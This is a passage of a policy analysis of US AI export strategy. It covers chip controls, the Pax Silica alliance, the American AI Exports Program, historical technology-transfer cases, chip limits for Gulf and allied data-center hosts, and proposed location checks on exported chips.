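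Lawfare goes further and suggests that American chip controls may have caused the problem, because Chinese developers who were short of chips learned to build cheaper models. That is possible, but the developers also had commercial reasons to cut costs. DeepSeek's chief executive has complained about bans on advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bans helped his company.

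The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. These would compete directly with the Chinese models, but American developers would be giving away weights they could otherwise keep. A developer that publishes a model cannot take it back from a rival or charge everyone who uses it. Accepting those losses to keep users seems reasonable for models well behind the frontier, but the losses would be very large for a human-level model.

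### Pax Silica and the value of allies

The United States needs its allies' help to keep advanced chips from China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips for American companies, according to Egan, and South Korean companies make much of the best memory. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments stopped cooperating with American export controls, Huawei's chip output could grow much faster.

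Pax Silica is the Trump administration's attempt to organize such countries. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) describes it as an American-led effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centers. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. The AI Opportunity Statement, another document about expanding access to AI and encouraging its use, had 35.

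Pax Silica grew quickly in June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the Commission signed on behalf of the European Union. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had also joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were about to join. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* lists the UAE, Qatar and India among the members. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement with the United States.

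Signing the declaration is a weak commitment, because it is a framework for cooperation and will protect the American lead only if members go on to open mines, build factories or keep equipment from China. Continued cooperation from some members, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, would be valuable even if they never hosted another American data center. The UAE brings money, energy and military bases but makes nothing that China needs to build chips. A quarrel with the Dutch government could therefore damage the chip controls more than a quarrel with Abu Dhabi, which is a reason to treat exports to the two kinds of partner differently.

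### A hold that customers can see

Egan compares American leadership in AI to the dollar-based financial system. In 2012 the United States used its influence to have SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, disconnect Iranian banks. Many people credit this with bringing Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. If the world ran on American AI, Washington could similarly threaten to cut countries off. It could also set security standards and watch for dangerous uses.

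Customers can see this too, and in June 2026 the administration demonstrated it by imposing export controls on Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, after disagreeing with the company about whether it was safe to release. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model entirely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the decision showed that the strategy behind its export program was "no longer relevant" to the people in charge.

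The decision, which the White House defended as a balance between innovation and national security, may be a one-off. But Chavez (2026) wrote in February in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that many countries were already working to reduce their dependence on the United States, even as Washington offered them "sovereign AI" on its own terms. American chips and models are good enough that most countries will keep buying them for now. They can also keep a second supplier, publish their own models or store data at home, each of which reduces what Washington could achieve by cutting them off.

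The threat to cut off access works only while customers depend on American supply, so Washington would do best to save it for emergencies. Foreign customers lost access in the Fable 5 dispute even though the dispute was with an American company.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The Commerce Department, which runs it, now calls it the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". Groups of companies assemble packages that include hardware, data services, models, security and applications. American officials present these packages to foreign buyers, who can choose the whole package or only parts of it. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the chosen groups also get faster export reviews, priority referrals for federal financing and help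 in dealing with foreign governments.

Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the program's rollout as delayed and sometimes confused before applications opened in April. Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and on November 16 the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that the chosen groups get government support, not an export contract. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package.

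Federal loans could make a difference in poorer countries. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, is allowed to have up to $135 billion outstanding and had used about $34 billion, leaving $101 billion. That would pay for about three projects the size of the $30 billion Stargate UAE if the bank financed nothing else. The UAE, with its huge sovereign wealth funds, needs such loans less than almost any other customer.

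The program has had little time to deliver anything, and some of its deals may not need it. The first project officials marketed under it was a data center in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already had customers. Just Security warned in June that the program could mostly take credit for deals that companies would have made anyway, and GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) raised the same possibility. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) noted that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had already launched large projects abroad through ordinary commercial channels.

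Just Security recommends concentrating on large, undecided countries that might otherwise build on Chinese technology. The export argument is most convincing for these countries, but they are also where the program will be least likely to succeed. Projects that cannot proceed without government help are often bad businesses, and governments that China is courting usually want to keep both suppliers. The Commerce Department's call for proposals named no priority countries.

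### If AI reaches human level

Sacks does not base his argument on human-level AI. In December 2025 he described chatbots as "really like a better web search" and rejected comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, partly because ordinary consumers could use the best models. This view already looks out of date, given how much research AI agents were doing at OpenAI and Anthropic by late 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that people who favored strict control worried that AI could be transformative enough to make it dangerous to share beyond a few close allies, a possibility Sacks played down.

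Human-level AI would weaken the case for selling chips abroad to raise revenue. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, each chip could do the work of two people, which adds up to eight years of work over four years. A chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server, so each year of work would cost $5,000 before electricity and other running costs. At that price, American companies would want every chip Nvidia could make. Nvidia could then earn as much by selling a chip at home as by exporting it, and each export would deprive American developers of the work that chip could do.

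Human-level AI would also weaken CUDA's hold on developers. Much of the cost of leaving Nvidia comes from rewriting and testing software, which such AI could do quickly and cheaply. Customers would still stay for better chips, but not out of habit or because their old code was written for CUDA. If each chip could do the work of two people, Beijing would also have even less reason to export Chinese chips while Chinese developers were short of them.

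If AI reaches human level, Washington's ability to deny access would become much more valuable, as long as the machines stayed under American control. An American company could stop serving its AI to a foreign customer within minutes. If the customer owned the chips and had a copy of the weights, Washington could only withhold future deliveries. So the closer AI gets to human level, the stronger the case for exporting services rather than chips, which is nearly the opposite of what G42 wants.

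How much market share matters depends on how AI would make a country powerful. If the first country to reach human-level AI gained a decisive advantage, a chip in Jakarta would count toward Sacks's 80 percent but would not help an American developer reach that level first. Market share would matter more if power came from using AI widely, as Jeffrey Ding's theory suggests, though his theory is about use at home. When a hospital in Riyadh uses American AI well, Saudi Arabia gets most of the benefit, and the United States gets the fees and perhaps some influence.

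Egan's plan to keep the frontier at home and sell the rest suits a world approaching human-level AI better than Sacks's plan does, but the Abu Dhabi campus may not fit her plan. She supports data centers in the Gulf if safeguards prevent the host countries from overtaking the United States in compute. The full campus would be so large that it would stay behind the frontier only if American developers built even larger sites at home.

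## What earlier technology exports did to the exporter's lead

Britain tried for more than a century to block exports of its industrial machines. The United States banned sharing nuclear technology in 1946 but reversed the ban within a decade. American companies helped Taiwan learn to make chips. Foreigners usually gained most when skilled people moved with the equipment. Whether the exporter lost its lead depended largely on whether it kept inventing.

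### Innovation against copying

Krugman's *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979) models a world with two regions. Companies in the leading region invent all new goods. Companies in the other region learn to make each good after a delay, then take over its production because their workers earn less. Workers in the leading region earn more only because nobody else can make the newest goods.

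Let g be the yearly growth in the number of goods, and t the share of the leader's exclusive goods that the follower learns to make each year. As Grossman and Helpman (1989) explain in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, the share of goods that only the leader can make settles at

g / (g + t)

Wages depend on this share, the size of each workforce and how readily buyers switch between goods. *Technology and Trade* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) sets out the conditions. If the two workforces are the same size, and a 1 percent rise in a good's price relative to another's cuts its relative sales by about 2 percent, the leader's wage is √(g/t) times the follower's. The last column of the table shows what the leader's wage can buy under the same assumptions, with the number of goods held fixed.

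| New goods per year (g) | Copying per year (t) | Goods only the leader can make | Leader's wage compared with the follower's | What the leader's wage can buy (no copying = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 80% | 2.0 times | 120 |
| 4% | 2% | 67% | 1.4 times | 114 |
| 4% | 4% | 50% | equal | 100 |
| 8% | 2% | 80% | 2.0 times | 120 |

Doubling the speed of copying cuts the leader's wage advantage from 100 percent to about 40 percent, and doubling the speed of innovation restores it. But the leader is better off with a little copying than with none, because some of its imports become cheaper and its workers can concentrate on newer goods. *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox* similarly finds that the leader gains from giving away technology while the follower has few of the new industries, but loses once the follower has many.

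In these terms, critics of the Abu Dhabi campus fear that it will raise t, while supporters of exports hope that foreign revenue will raise g. But Krugman held both rates fixed. When Grossman and Helpman let companies decide how much to spend on inventing and copying, the effect of a larger workforce on relative wages reversed. The table illustrates a mechanism and does not predict what AI exports would do.

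### When a partner improves at the leader's specialty

*Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004) disputes the common claim that a rich country must gain overall from its trading partners' progress. In its example, the United States has 100 workers, China has 1,000, and both can make the same two goods. The United States is better at both, but its advantage is larger in good 1, so it exports good 1 and imports good 2.

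| Situation | American income per person |
|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 |
| Free trade | 1.0 |
| China becomes 4 times as productive in good 2, its own export | 2.0 |
| China instead becomes 16 times as productive in good 1, the American export | 0.5 |

In the last case, good 2 costs four times as much labor as good 1 in both countries. Neither country has a reason to trade, so the United States loses all its gains from trade, although its workers are as productive as before. Samuelson admitted that this example was overdramatic. In a version with three goods, trade continues after China's progress, and American income falls by 21 percent.

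He did not conclude that countries should restrict trade. He thought a democracy that tried to protect itself this way might often end up "gratuitously shooting itself in the foot". In his example, China's progress could also come from its own inventions, which an American export ban would not stop.

Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan replied in *The Muddles over Outsourcing* that the debate had confused buying services abroad with the growth of skills abroad. Buying a service where it is cheaper normally makes a country richer. Growing skills abroad can hurt the country if they push down the price of its exports, as Harry Johnson had shown in 1955. But the three economists doubted that this would happen to the United States, partly because countries with similar skills tend to sell each other different varieties of the same kinds of goods.

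*A Global View of Productivity Growth in China* (Hsieh and Ossa, 2016) found that China's productivity growth between 1995 and 2007 reduced no country's income in its sample by more than 0.2 percent. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2012) found in simulations that most countries, including rich ones, gain far more when China catches up in its weakest industries than when all its industries grow equally fast.

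These are estimates of income, though, and a country can become richer while its lead shrinks. Huang, Kleinman and colleagues (2025) found that productivity growth in Japan and China lowered the United States' relative income but raised its welfare. That trade-off is worthwhile in ordinary trade, but it would not be if human-level AI gave the leading country a decisive advantage, because relative position would then matter more than cheaper goods.

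### British machinery

Parliament passed its first ban on exporting textile equipment in 1695 and added many more in the eighteenth century. By 1786 the laws also covered tools for metalworking, papermaking, glass, pottery and leather. Other laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Parliament passed some of these laws in response to men like John Holker, a Jacobite exile from near Manchester who worked for the French government. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he obtained samples of English tools and lured experienced workmen to France.

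The laws on emigration were hard to enforce. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) describes in a footnote how Samuel Mearbeck, a Sheffield man, reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted a line of verse that blames whoever imposes an oath for what people swear.

More important emigrants included Samuel Slater, who had learned to run the new cotton-spinning machines in Derbyshire. He memorized their design, left Britain in 1789, and helped open a mill in Rhode Island the next year. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building textile machines in what is now Belgium around 1799, and his family's company became one of the largest machine makers in Europe.

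In 1824 Parliament stopped trying to keep workers at home but kept most of the machinery ban. Engineers could now legally go abroad to build the same spinning machines that their employers were forbidden to export. The Board of Trade licensed some machines and refused others, and Jeremy describes the policy as increasingly contradictory and unenforceable. Manufacturers complained that the ban lost them sales and, as Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes, encouraged other countries to develop their own machines. Parliament ended the ban in 1843.

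Britain still led the United States in income per person a generation after it ended its ban on machinery exports. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) reproduces historical estimates in which Britain was 22 percent ahead in 1820, with the ban in force, and 27 percent ahead in 1870. By 1950 the United States was 53 percent ahead.

Brezis and her coauthors offer an explanation that has little to do with exports. Experience with an old technology helps little with a fundamentally new one. The new technology at first works no better than the old one, so companies in the leading country, which pay high wages, see no profit in switching. Poorer countries give up less by switching, so they adopt it first. Jeffrey Ding's explanation, that the United States was better at spreading new technology through its economy, fits the same figures, and America's larger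 population and natural resources must also have helped.

Machinery exports probably did more harm in cotton. Platt Brothers of Oldham sold spinning machines around the world, including to Japan, whose mills later took many of Lancashire's customers. British exports of cotton cloth fell from about seven billion yards in 1913 to under two billion in 1938. In 1929 Platt bought the rights to an automatic loom from the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda's company. This resembles Samuelson's bad case, but it came more than eighty years after the ban ended, and low Japanese wages, foreign tariffs and the Depression also contributed.

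### Nuclear secrets and Atoms for Peace

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the US government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Soviet spies had obtained the main American plutonium design during the war, so the law came too late to protect it. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though probably a year or two later. Britain developed its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Washington resumed cooperation in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The ban had delayed Britain somewhat and made it repeat expensive work.

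President Eisenhower changed course in December 1953 with his Atoms for Peace speech. A 1954 law allowed American companies to export civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The United States then supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries and trained many of their scientists, including more than a thousand from India.

India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Indian scientists had separated the plutonium themselves. An American refusal to export might have slowed India, but it would not have stopped Canada from selling the reactor. America's main rival, the Soviet Union, already had the bomb, so civilian exports did more to create new nuclear powers than to strengthen that rival.

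Exports made American reactor designs the world standard. French, German and Japanese companies first built them under license and later improved them. Sharing the designs created competitors, but they took the lead in construction after American companies had almost stopped building. Domestic orders had collapsed in the 1970s, for reasons that included high costs, slower growth in electricity demand and the accident at Three Mile Island.

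In 2009 a South Korean group won the contract to build the UAE's first nuclear power station, beating a group that included General Electric. The South Korean group had based its design on an American one. The same year, the UAE agreed with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, so it runs modern reactors without making their fuel.

### Chip manufacturing in Taiwan

In 1976 the American electronics company RCA licensed an aging chipmaking process to a Taiwanese government institute and trained several dozen of its engineers. Eleven years later Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips. TSMC made only chips that other companies designed, which let start-ups like Nvidia sell advanced chips without paying for a factory.

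American customers gained a great deal from cheaper and better computer hardware. Bhagwati and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Catherine Mann that global production cut hardware prices by 10 to 30 percent and added about 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2002. That estimate covers hardware from all countries, and Taiwan's chips were only part of it. By about 2018 TSMC had overtaken Intel in making the most advanced chips, and Intel's competitor AMD won back customers with processors made in Taiwan.

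The United States kept its lead in chip design, but its companies now depend on TSMC to make most of their advanced chips, so a blockade of Taiwan would stop most American progress in AI hardware. Congress approved $39 billion in 2022 to bring chip factories back. TSMC delayed its first plant in Arizona by about a year, partly because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan.

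RCA's license was only one cause of Taiwan's rise in chipmaking. The Taiwanese government supported the industry for decades, rising factory costs pushed companies to specialize, and Intel made expensive mistakes. *Productivity Catch-Up or Factor Shift in the Race for Global Industrial Dominance* (Lai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied industries in which one group of countries overtook another between 1996 and 2007. It found that the main cause was usually growth in capital and skilled labor, a pattern that fits Taiwan. If RCA had refused to license its technology, Taiwan could probably have bought an old process from another company.

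### What decided the outcomes

Slater took no machine with him, but he did more for American spinning than a smuggled machine would have. Grace's Guide notes that foreigners who bought British machines or learned the designs often made little progress until experienced engineers joined them. This is because, as Brezis and her coauthors explain, much of the knowledge people gain on the job is hard to write down, so it passes mainly through personal contact. RCA's engineers taught the Taiwanese in person, and decades later TSMC had to send its own people to Arizona.

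Foreign training is not essential, however. Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) found in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* that fewer than one in ten Chinese patents in technologies critical to defense involve an inventor with American experience or training. A large country with good universities can produce most of the skilled people it needs. Keeping know-how out of the Gulf would limit the UAE, which has far fewer engineers, more than it would limit China.

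Continued innovation protected exporters' leads better than secrecy did. Britain stayed ahead for decades after its machine designs spread, and American chip designers kept their lead while factories moved to Asia. But both countries eventually lost their lead in areas where they stopped improving fast enough.

Withholding a technology has less effect when buyers can get it elsewhere. By the 1840s Belgian and American companies could make many of the machines that Britain refused to sell, so the main effect of the ban was to lose British companies orders. American companies became so dependent on TSMC because nobody could easily replace it. Huawei makes few AI chips, so the position of American AI chips is closer to TSMC's than to that of the British machine makers, and Washington can withhold them to more effect than Britain could withhold spinning machines.

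### Where AI data centers differ

The UAE is receiving chips without learning to make them, and local engineers learn little about training frontier models by running a data center. The closest precedent is the UAE's nuclear power station, which depends on imported fuel much as a data center depends on new chips every few years. As long as developers keep their research staff and methods at home, the UAE should catch up more slowly than Taiwan did.

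The United States could still come to depend on the countries that host its AI training clusters. Brookings calls Taiwan a "useful, if imperfect" analogy and warns that concentrating clusters abroad could draw the United States into new commitments to defend them, though it considers a concentration as extreme as Taiwan's unlikely. American developers could rebuild the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity elsewhere within a few years if they had the chips, whereas Congress is still paying to recover chipmaking skills that took Taiwan decades to build.

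Human-level AI would weaken the most reassuring lesson from these cases, that machines are of limited use to a country without people who understand them. Unlike a spinning machine, a human-level model could explain how it was made, write the software for a successor and teach local engineers. Exporting chips together with the weights of such a model would therefore transfer both the equipment and the expertise.

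Human-level AI would probably supply the missing skill first in AI research, which consists mostly of writing software and running experiments on chips. Chipmaking would take longer, because much of what TSMC's engineers know is not in any document a model could learn from, and even an AI that was a brilliant engineer would need lithography machines and months of trial production. A host that had the weights could therefore stop depending on others for models while still relying on foreign chips.

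RCA could not take back what it had taught Taiwan's engineers. Similarly, an AI developer that kept its model weights at home and sold only access could withdraw its engineers from Abu Dhabi, but it could not take back what people there had already learned from them.

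## Which partners, which work and how much

Washington can restrict AI exports without banning them by deciding which countries host American chips, what the chips are used for there and how many each country gets. The best-known compromise is to train models at home and run them abroad. This protects the American lead less than it used to, because running a model abroad puts its weights at the foreign site, and developers now do much of their research by running models. Keeping unreleased models at home and limiting the number of chips abroad would protect the lead more. Allies such as Canada and Norway are safer hosts than the Gulf states, though most allies build data centers more slowly.

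### Proposals between a ban and free export

Egan wants frontier training to stay in the United States and its closest allies. Under this proposal, if American companies ran short of power at home, the only other countries where they would train frontier models are Australia and Britain, the other members of the AUKUS defense pact. A training run can produce a model with dangerous abilities that nobody expected, and Egan wants the host country to be able to handle such a discovery securely. Other partners would get less advanced compute.

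Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a much wider coalition of democracies, which could include Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the European Union. It would be a loose network without a formal organization. Members could approve one another's data center investments faster, agree on common security standards and get better access to American chips than other countries. The Diffusion Rule also favored some countries, but Washington wrote it alone, whereas coalition members would ideally negotiate the terms.

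One argument for the coalition is its combined electricity supply. China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours in 2023 and the United States 4,300, but adding American allies and India would put the democracies well ahead. This comparison exaggerates what allies can offer, because homes and factories already use most of that electricity. A useful host needs spare power at a site where data centers can be built.

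The two plans differ most clearly over India. As a democracy, India would belong in a coalition of democracies. Egan reports that AI chips have been smuggled to Russia through India, and would offer it a separate agreement that does not include frontier training. Whether a country is democratic affects how its government is likely to use AI, but is a poor guide to how well a data center there could resist spies.

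A Brookings paper from August 2026 argues that the government should work out which assets and kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what terms. That approach is more useful than a single rule for all foreign sites. Brookings has not yet settled on a plan, but it intends to develop a method for comparing the risks by about May 2027. By then, companies will have chosen many of the sites that open in 2028.

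Supporters of the Gulf deals think such caution undervalues willing partners. Soliman (2025) warns that China will quickly fill the gap if Washington turns away from the UAE and Saudi Arabia because they are not democracies. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the deals could tie both countries to American technology and direct their capital toward American AI. Soliman's warning is weak for large data centers while Huawei has so few chips to export. The argument about capital is stronger, although Gulf funds can also invest in sites outside the Gulf.

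### How many chips keep a company a generation behind

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let Emirati companies have only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), they estimated that a company with 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, the most the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it, would be about twelve months behind the frontier. More than about 400,000 within two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on course to build frontier-scale data centers. More than a million for a single company could be enough for the world's largest training cluster.

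These limits concern frontier training and would not prevent every dangerous use. The US government runs advanced nuclear simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer with 44,000 AI chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that tens of thousands of chips would be enough to model nuclear weapons, but consider a lower limit impractical because customers can already rent clusters of that size remotely.

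A fixed limit goes out of date as frontier clusters grow. If the largest American cluster has F H100-equivalents, and the largest clusters grow by a factor of g each year, a company that should stay t years behind can have at most

F / g^t

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The table uses that growth rate and assumes the largest cluster has two million H100-equivalents.

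| Intended distance behind the frontier | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.26 million |
| 1 year | 800,000 |
| 2 years | 320,000 |

In this example, a company with 320,000 chips would be two years behind. If it got no more chips, it would be three years behind a year later. An agreement would therefore need a formula for the limit, or a date on which the two governments revise it. The UAE would be unlikely to accept a fixed limit that became stricter every year.

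If the reports of G42's allocation are right, it will get about 300,000 H100-equivalents a year, counting each newer chip as three H100s. At that rate, it would almost reach the 2027 limit in the first year and pass a million in the fourth.

A limit on a company's chips restricts how much AI it can run more reliably than it restricts the quality of its models. Chinese developers had far less compute than American ones, yet in April 2026 their best model was only about eight months behind the frontier. G42 can download the models Chinese developers publish. Under the middle assumptions used earlier for human-level AI, 320,000 H100-equivalents could run about 213,000 AI workers, compared with five million on the full Abu Dhabi campus.

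The limit also excludes chips that American companies own in the same country, which the host government could seize and pool with its own. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want to divide sales among several companies partly because this would make pooling harder, but they also want an overall limit in case a government tries it anyway.

### Gulf states and allies as hosts

The UAE can build about as fast as the United States and somewhat faster than the allies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues have estimates for. The allies compare well on most other points.

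| Possible host | Speed and power | Capital | Physical security | Law and politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Fast in the UAE | Very large state funds | Within range of Iranian drones | Rulers can approve projects, or change the terms, quickly |
| Canada | Somewhat slower than the US, with ample hydropower | Large pension funds | Shares air defense with the US | Independent courts, but strained relations with Washington |
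| Norway | Ample hydropower, but a full grid queue | Very large state fund | NATO member near Russian naval bases | Independent courts |
| Finland | Fast permits, but transmission bottlenecks | Limited | NATO member with a long Russian border | Independent courts and EU rules |
| Australia | Plenty of sun and land, but no known large AI cluster by June 2026 | Large pension funds | Far from most threats | Close intelligence ties with the US |
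| Britain | Slow grid connections and expensive power | Large financial center | NATO member with nuclear weapons | Close intelligence ties with the US |
| Japan | Imports most of its fuel | Large investors, such as SoftBank | Within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles | US treaty ally whose law favors AI training |

Norway is a good example of what a reliable ally can offer and how long it takes. Nscale is building a data center near Narvik with OpenAI as its customer. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the builder has contracts for 100 megawatts and plans to finish in 2027. Abu Dhabi had twice that capacity complete by December 2026. Nscale also wants to build up to one gigawatt in Hemnes, farther south, but according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026), other projects would first have to drop out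 of an overfull queue for grid connections.

No small country can easily power a five-gigawatt campus like Abu Dhabi's. Viseth (2026), in *Dette burde vært sommerens store nyhet*, gives Norway's record electricity demand as about 25 gigawatts, so such a campus would need a fifth of that. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. A coalition would therefore need many smaller sites, which are safer from attack but less convenient for training one very large model.

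The institutions that make allies dependable also slow them down. A Canadian government that wanted to seize a data center would have to deal with courts, a parliament and a free press, and so would a company that wanted to build one against its neighbors' wishes. Egan notes that Saudi Arabia's ruler can change a law within weeks if it gets in the way of his plans. A developer benefits from this only while it is part of those plans.

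An ally's laws can still create problems for AI sites there. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to customers' encrypted data, and American officials objected. Copyright law also matters if a site trains models. Japan's law is unusually permissive, while Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025.

Australia has the best precedent for very sensitive work. Pine Gap, a secret American-Australian base in the desert, has operated under a 1966 treaty with staff from both countries. Egan suggests building a similarly remote AI data center to American security standards. A treaty could settle in advance who may enter the building and who controls the machines, more firmly than an ordinary lease can. The site would need a large, constant power supply, probably from solar panels and many batteries.

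Gulf capital is harder to replace than Gulf electricity, but it can be invested elsewhere. MGX, for example, is backing a data center project of more than $30 billion in France. Gulf companies also need outside money. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for its data centers.

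### Why allies hesitate

Allies have to decide whether they can depend on Washington. Egan reported in 2025 that even close allies were calling for compute from outside the United States. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain, Norway and Finland, that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. He withdrew the threat within days. The Fable 5 dispute in June gave foreign customers another reason to worry, because they lost access to a model over a quarrel that did not involve them.

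Phillips-Robins and colleagues call such worries understandable but consider American technology, capital and leadership indispensable. They are right about chips. Allies might accept American terms for that reason, but they could still look for alternatives. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has urged middle powers to work together, and some of them could form AI partnerships without the United States.

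Hosting American data centers would give allies some protection against losing access, because Washington would hurt its own companies if it cut off a site in Norway, for example. Export terms negotiated with allies, especially if Congress had approved them, would also be harder to abandon than terms Washington had set alone.

Egan recommends confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data encrypted even while the chips process it. A Norwegian ministry could then use an American company's cloud without letting the company read its files. However, the company would also find it harder to notice a customer using the chips for something forbidden. So confidential computing suits customers the company has already checked, such as hospitals and ministries, better than unknown buyers.

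### What remains of "train at home, run abroad"

Keeping training at home and running finished models (inference) in partner countries once seemed a sensible way to share AI without sharing the ability to build frontier models. Training a frontier model took a huge cluster and drew on a developer's most valuable methods. Running a finished model took a smaller cluster and fewer of those methods, and customers abroad wanted it done near them.

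However, the rule never protected the weights, because a site needs a copy of them to run the model. In 2025, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed that large Gulf data centers meet roughly the standard the US government sets for contractors handling unclassified data. That standard may be reasonable for a model that will soon be out of date, but it would not stop a top-priority operation by China's intelligence services.

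Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. Reinforcement learning is a common way to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and for long tasks it can take most of the compute.

Suppose inference takes 80 percent of the work of training a model. A developer could do that part in Abu Dhabi, adjust the weights in Texas, and truthfully say that it trains only at home. The Abu Dhabi site would still receive successive versions of an unreleased model. Brookings avoids this loophole by counting inference for research, as well as training, as frontier development. The loophole is large because AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", according to the International Energy Agency, which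 Brookings cites.

Inspectors would struggle to enforce the rule because the same chips can do both kinds of work. Governments could require slower connections between groups of chips, which would make a very large training run less efficient. But reinforcement learning needs fast connections mainly where the developer adjusts the weights, so a site with slower ones could still generate a model's attempts at tasks for a training run elsewhere.

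If AI reaches human level, running it abroad means placing a workforce abroad. A government that took over the site and the weights could use that workforce without training anything first.

Most customers don't need a nearby data center. Abu Dhabi is about 13,000 kilometers from Texas, and signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a question and its answer spend at least 130 milliseconds in transit. That delay matters for robots and live translation but not for an agent that works on a program for an hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that delay is not important in most current uses of AI. Data laws are a better reason than delay to run some models abroad.

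The useful part of the rule is to keep unreleased models and the methods behind them in the United States, or perhaps in an ally that has accepted an arrangement like Pine Gap's. Other sites could run models already on sale, for outside customers only. A developer can enforce this more easily than a ban on training because it decides which weights to send. The rule would still need a limit on chips, since a released model can also do valuable work. If the model on sale were close to human level, the developer would do better to keep the weights at home and sell access from there, even if it lost customers whose laws require local processing.

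### Conditions and how they fail

American ownership and operation make it less likely that a site's managers will pass chips or computing time to China, because American courts can punish the company and its executives. But American ownership gives little protection against the host government, which controls the land and the electricity. An American company can also give China computing time unintentionally, because cloud companies often know little about what their customers do with the chips.

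A limit on each country's share of compute reduces the host's leverage and the damage an enemy could do with one attack. If a single-digit share of the world's compute gives a host real power, the Diffusion Rule's limit of 7 percent of a large American company's compute may be too high for a country that the US government doesn't fully trust. A limit on shares doesn't prevent the theft of model weights.

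Location checks are meant to catch smuggled chips. A trusted computer in Dubai could send a random number to a chip, which would sign it with a secret key and send it back. If the reply arrived within four milliseconds, the chip could be at most 400 kilometers away. Western China is more than 2,000 kilometers from the UAE, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

Congress is considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, which may become part of the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia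 did not respond to a request to confirm this.

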